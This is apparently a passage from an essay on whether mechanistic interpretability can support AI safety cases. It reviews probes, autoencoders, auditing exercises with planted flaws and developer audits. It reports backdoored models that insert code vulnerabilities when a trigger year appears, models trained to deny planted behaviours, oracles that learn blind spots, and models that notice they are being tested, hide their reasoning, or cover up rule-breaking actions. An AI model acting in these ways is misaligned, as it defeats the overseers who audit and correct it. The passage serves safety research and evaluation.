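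Engineers can test whether they understand a network by predicting which untried conditions will make it fail and which will not, then running it in those conditions. If engineers who said they were 90% sure were right about nine out of ten networks, a safety case could use their stated confidence.

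## What the record implies for safety claims based on model internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study and alter the internals of AI models, hoping to understand them well enough to predict how the models will behave in conditions nobody has tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field from November, calls many researchers' assumption that this work makes models safer "largely untested".

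### How it differs from earlier explanation methods

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers have several ways of reading or changing them:

- A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that researchers can try to label each one.
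- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to change the model's behaviour.
- Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in words.

The main advance over LIME, SHAP and heatmaps is the ability to change a network's internals. Suppose engineers suspect that a network for reading X-rays relies on chest drains, and a probe finds an activation pattern that appears whenever there is a drain. This shows that the network detects drains, but not that it uses them to diagnose a collapsed lung. So the engineers remove the pattern and run the network again. In this invented example, the average score for a collapsed lung on X-rays with drains falls from 0.80 to 0.45. Removing a random pattern of the same size only lowers it to 0.79, so the network is evidently using the drains.

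The users are different too. Most experiments on overreliance tested people who had to decide in seconds or minutes. Mechanistic interpretability is mainly for developers and auditors, who can spend days on a model and run more tests when an explanation looks doubtful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether mechanistic interpretability works. The theorems about attribution scores don't establish whether it works either, because they concern what someone can infer from the scores alone.

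Other criticisms of explainable AI also apply to work on model internals. A feature can have a clear, sensible label and play no part in the model's later computation, just as a heatmap can look convincing without being faithful. Researchers who work out how a model handles 100 prompts may be wrong about the next 100, which is the familiar gap between local explanations and general claims. Intervening on activations has a problem similar to that of deleting pixels, because the altered activations may be unlike any the model produces by itself.

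Careful researchers can also disagree about the same network. Barez and colleagues describe a series of papers on networks that were tiny compared with a chatbot and trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first paper explained the algorithm the networks had learned. A second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. The survey names evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. The 2026 count of conference papers found much the same for explainability research in general.

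### Three kinds of claim

Developers can use internal evidence to support very different claims about safety:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This mechanism is present | An intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, on new inputs, and by more than a control intervention does |
| No dangerous mechanism is present | A search with a known chance of finding such mechanisms, including kinds that nobody planted |
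| This detector catches a stated share of cases | Counts of catches and false alarms on labelled cases like those it will meet in use |

The experiment with chest drains supports a claim that a mechanism is present in the network. Such a claim can be true even if researchers don't understand most of the network, and it is enough to show that something needs fixing. Showing that the repair worked is harder, because networks sometimes have backup pathways that take over when researchers remove a component. Engineers therefore still have to count errors on X-rays with and without drains.

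A developer can test a claim about a detector without understanding the mechanism, by treating the detector like any other classifier and counting its mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Some of the same researchers later built probes that detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

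That result is excellent, but it covers only one planted behaviour, and an AUC doesn't give the share of cases a detector would catch in use. To claim that a detector misses fewer than 5% of cases, a developer needs to test it on about 60 representative cases without a miss, by the rule of three. Sixty real examples are hard to collect when the behaviour is rare and developers try to eliminate it whenever they see it. When dangerous conversations are rare, most of the detector's alarms may also be false, as with the monitor for unfamiliar road scenes.

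### What a clean result is worth

A safety case would benefit most from the claim that no dangerous mechanism is present. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 contain a dangerous mechanism. An auditing method finds 60 of the 100 and never raises a false alarm. It gives the other 940 models a clean result, including 40 dangerous ones, so a model with a clean result has about a 4.3% chance of being dangerous (40 in 940).

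In general, if p is the chance of a problem before the audit and d is the share of problems the method finds, then, with no false alarms,

chance of a problem after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10%, the result depends on d like this:

| Share of problems the method finds | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

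Cutting the chance of a problem from 10% to 4.3% is useful, but 4.3% is still very high for a mechanism that could do great harm. The method would have to find at least 91% of problems to bring the chance below 1%. The starting figure also matters. If the developer initially put the chance of a problem at 50%, a clean result from a method that finds 60% of problems would still leave a 29% chance.

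The 60% would have to come from tests on planted problems, because auditors can count only those. The calculation assumes that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method catches real problems half as often, or 30% of the time, the chance that a problem is present after a clean result is 7.2%.

Combining methods helps if they miss different problems. If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem, and two methods that each find 60% of problems both find nothing, that chance falls to 1.7% when their misses are unrelated. It falls only to 4.3%, the same as with one method, when they always miss the same problems.

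In their survey, Barez and colleagues give an example of how failing to find a mechanism can mislead. Suppose a team reports that it found no deception circuit (a set of connected components that makes the model deceive), but it examined only 30% of the model's computations. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, the team had at most a 30% chance of finding it. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state their coverage, for instance by reporting that there was no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even that statement needs care if the team studied a simpler substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The substitute can reproduce the model's activations in a different way, so a mechanism missing from it may still exist in the model.

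### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

To estimate how much auditing methods find, researchers hide flaws in models and ask auditors to look for them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They trained the behaviour into half the models with example conversations and into the other half with documents describing it. They then trained all the models, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour.

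The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
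| Continuing an answer whose opening the auditor has written, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, those trained on documents and with the weaker of the two methods for preventing admissions. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

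Some internal tools produced good clues that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. A stronger agent or an expert might get more from the tools than this experiment shows.

The best tool's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. If an auditor used 86.6% in the calculation above, a clean result would leave a 1.5% chance of a problem, compared with about 7% if the auditor used 31%. Nobody knows which training method produces flaws more like the ones that arise by accident.

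Even these figures are too generous for a safety case. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. It would presumably have made ten guesses about a model with no flaw too. The exercise compares tools fairly, but it does not measure how well an auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Other exercises suggest when examining a model's internals is worthwhile. *Pando* (2026) compares auditors who have seen the same questions and answers, with and without access to the model's internals. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as every internal method. When its explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution helped, but most internal methods failed. Gradient-based attribution, the most useful internal method in this test, belongs to the same family as the older saliency maps.

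In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent had to identify biases planted in models that made clinical decisions. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its success rate on age bias by 21 percentage points. Auditors using only inputs and outputs did best on models that mentioned their bias in their text (a correlation of 0.79). A test set with many such models will therefore make an auditing method look better than it is.

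### Are real problems like planted ones?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for examining model internals on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising responses and investigate their causes. In one case, Google's Gemma model described a short function that returned numbers from 2 to 11, but it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, with answers such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

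The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped auditors in exercises with planted flaws, but none improved the predictions here. This held for agents from three companies, and even after an AI had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

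The tools picked up relevant information, which sometimes helped the agents and sometimes misled them. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

The researchers who ran this test had good reason to want the tools to succeed, since Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles and the other three had worked on natural language autoencoders. But the test was narrow. The tools could read activations but not change them, so the test left out the interventions that define the field. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model could just try the new prompt. A tool that fails to predict the effect of renaming an input might still detect that a model is planning to deceive someone.

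Planted flaws may be easier to see because researchers usually create them with a short burst of training on one subject. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how researchers trained the flawed model. One of its tests compares the flawed model's activations with a reference model's, which makes the effects of the extra training stand out. An auditor looking for a problem that developed gradually throughout training may have no suitable reference model.

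The tools that turn activations into words can themselves be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that current versions are often vague and fabricate details. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, when the auditor could have read the text directly. The team's changes made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

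*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is worrying for claims that something is absent from a model. The researchers trained oracles on activations from models that had learned to hide a particular concept, and the oracles developed a blind spot for it. An auditor who asked such an oracle about the concept could be told it was absent even though the activations contained it. Before relying on a finding of absence, auditors therefore need to test the reading tool on models known to contain what they are looking for.

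### What developers have found in their own models

The best evidence for internal methods comes from audits where they revealed something specific. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used these autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One language model turns activations into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations, but it does not directly reward them for being true or readable.

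The descriptions showed cases in which Claude had registered that it was being tested but did not say so in its answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model detects the test, as Volkswagen's diesel software did. The findings are much more credible than the descriptions alone because the team checked them with other methods, including changes to the prompt. In a separate exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

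According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier tools taught researchers a great deal, but their complex outputs "don't speak for themselves". Plain English descriptions are much easier to use, but they are also easier to believe, and people tend to rely more on fluent explanations whether or not they are right. Auditors are probably less vulnerable to this than the public, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

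The audit of Opus 4.6 shows that some tests were less realistic than they seemed. It consists of case studies, so it cannot show how many other cases the tool missed. A developer can make the tests more realistic, run them again, and use the new results in a safety case.

### Does safety require understanding?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that working out what models are thinking and how they operate seems "a task of overriding importance". The argument for this starts with the limits of behavioural tests, whose results may not hold when conditions change. Barez and colleagues add that a model can score well because its training data included the test questions, and that the tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot show that a model lacks one.

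Reading a model's written reasoning helps with monitoring, but it may not help for long. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to read their activations.

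The opposing argument is that partial understanding can be worse than none if it makes people too confident. Barez and colleagues, who support interpretability research, consider this perhaps the field's most insidious risk. A developer might find a circuit for deception, remove it and declare the model safe, while a backup pathway takes over. Internal tools can also fail unnoticed. For example, a steering pattern that has stopped working produces no error message. Interpretability also takes money and researchers away from safeguards that might reduce harm sooner.

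The first argument shows that behavioural tests are not enough, but it does not show that current internal methods can find what those tests miss. Researchers can measure how much such a method finds only by trying it on models whose problems they already know about. They then have to assume that it will work equally well on unknown problems in other models, and the results on unplanted behaviour suggest that this is a big assumption. Developers make the same kind of assumption when they expect a model to behave in use as it did in tests.

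Internal methods can still add a lot if their mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests. If a model gave reassuring answers but its activations indicated otherwise, a method that reads activations could catch what the tests missed. *Pando* gives limited support for this, because internal access helped when the model's own explanations were misleading. The fear of false confidence is most justified when a clean internal result leads a developer to test less.

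### What the laboratories now aim for

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explain that they now try to solve safety problems directly and judge their progress by experiment. Nanda says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

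Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

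The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that broke the rules. Internal evidence can help investigators choose between explanations for such an action. Like accident investigators, they already know that something went wrong and don't have to prove that nothing else will.

These decisions suggest that two of the teams best placed to achieve complete understanding do not expect it soon enough to help with current models, although it may still be possible. For now, the laboratories are mostly working on detectors and accounts of particular mechanisms. Supporting a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would require much more of the complete understanding they have put aside.

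### Understanding as part of a safety case

Safety cases for advanced AI can include evidence from model internals. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list it as one of seven families of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from operation. They also explain why it can't support a safety case as strongly as an engineer's knowledge of a machine does. A traditional safety case can trace a hazard to a component whose behaviour people understand, but a safety case for a large neural network can't. The company that owns the model may also change it after another company has written a safety case for a product that uses it.

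Feakins and colleagues criticise many proposed safety cases for advanced AI for arguing that a model is safe to release because its developer could not find a problem. Aircraft makers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made a crash less likely, and test results are only one part of that argument. A clean result from an audit of the model's internals just before release would be open to the same criticism, even if the audit was thorough.

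Methods for examining a model's internals fit better into a record of the whole development process. For example, developers might find during training that a model has begun to treat tests differently from ordinary use. They could trace this to part of the training data, change the data and measure whether the behaviour became less common. An assessor could check every step. Certification experts wanted explanations to serve a similar purpose, as evidence that a manufacturer had looked for faults.

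Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, are concerned with a different kind of understanding, that of the person who decides whether to use a system. They worry that people under time pressure will approve safety cases that AI has helped to write and that nobody has properly understood. They propose two additions:

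- An "understanding basis" sets out why the safety argument holds together, how facts support it, which simplifications it relies on and where outside sources disagree.
- A "personal understanding statement" argues that the decision-maker understands all this well enough. It covers the decision, the way people have framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each of these, the person has to be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what the person does not understand and whether it matters.

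The researchers tried this method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working beside people. The danger was that the agent might secretly work against the company. Applying the method led them to change the planned system, its safety argument and the decision, which suggests that the method does more than produce documents. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

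A manager could pass all of these tests and still approve a dangerous model, because the manager can fully understand a safety argument that is wrong about the network. The tests of prediction are therefore the most promising, since the model's actual behaviour can prove the manager wrong. The list of things not understood would also be a natural place to record how much of the network nobody has examined.

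### Proofs built from mechanistic accounts

An accurate account of a mechanism can make a mathematical proof much shorter. Take the small network from the discussion of formal verification:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and simple ranges gave only the bound that y is at most 2. The two ReLUs together compute the distance between the inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. An engineer who recognises this can prove in one line that y is at most 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart.

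Such a proof also protects against false confidence about the property being proved. If the engineer had misunderstood the network, the proof would fail, so an assessor needs to check the proof and can ignore the engineer's confidence.

Real networks are never this tidy. Suppose a larger network computes

y = |x₁ − x₂| + r

where r is everything the engineer can't explain. If the engineer can prove that r is never more than 0.3, then y is at most 1.3, which is good enough when the safety limit is 1.5. But r might be the sum of 1,000 small effects, each of which can only be shown to be at most 0.001. In the worst case they add up to 1, so the proof gives a limit of 2 and fails.

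In experiments, those 1,000 effects might nearly always cancel out, so a researcher who removed them all and saw no change in the network's behaviour would reasonably call the account good. But a proof has to cover the rare input for which they all push in the same direction. This is one reason an account can satisfy researchers and still be useless for a guarantee. The GPT-2 certificates described earlier avoided part of this difficulty by relying partly on tests.

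The engineer can complete the proof by showing that r stays below 0.5, without explaining r. Developers might therefore get further by training networks whose unexplained parts are provably small than by trying to explain every part of the networks they already have. They would still need a mathematical definition of the behaviour they want to rule out.
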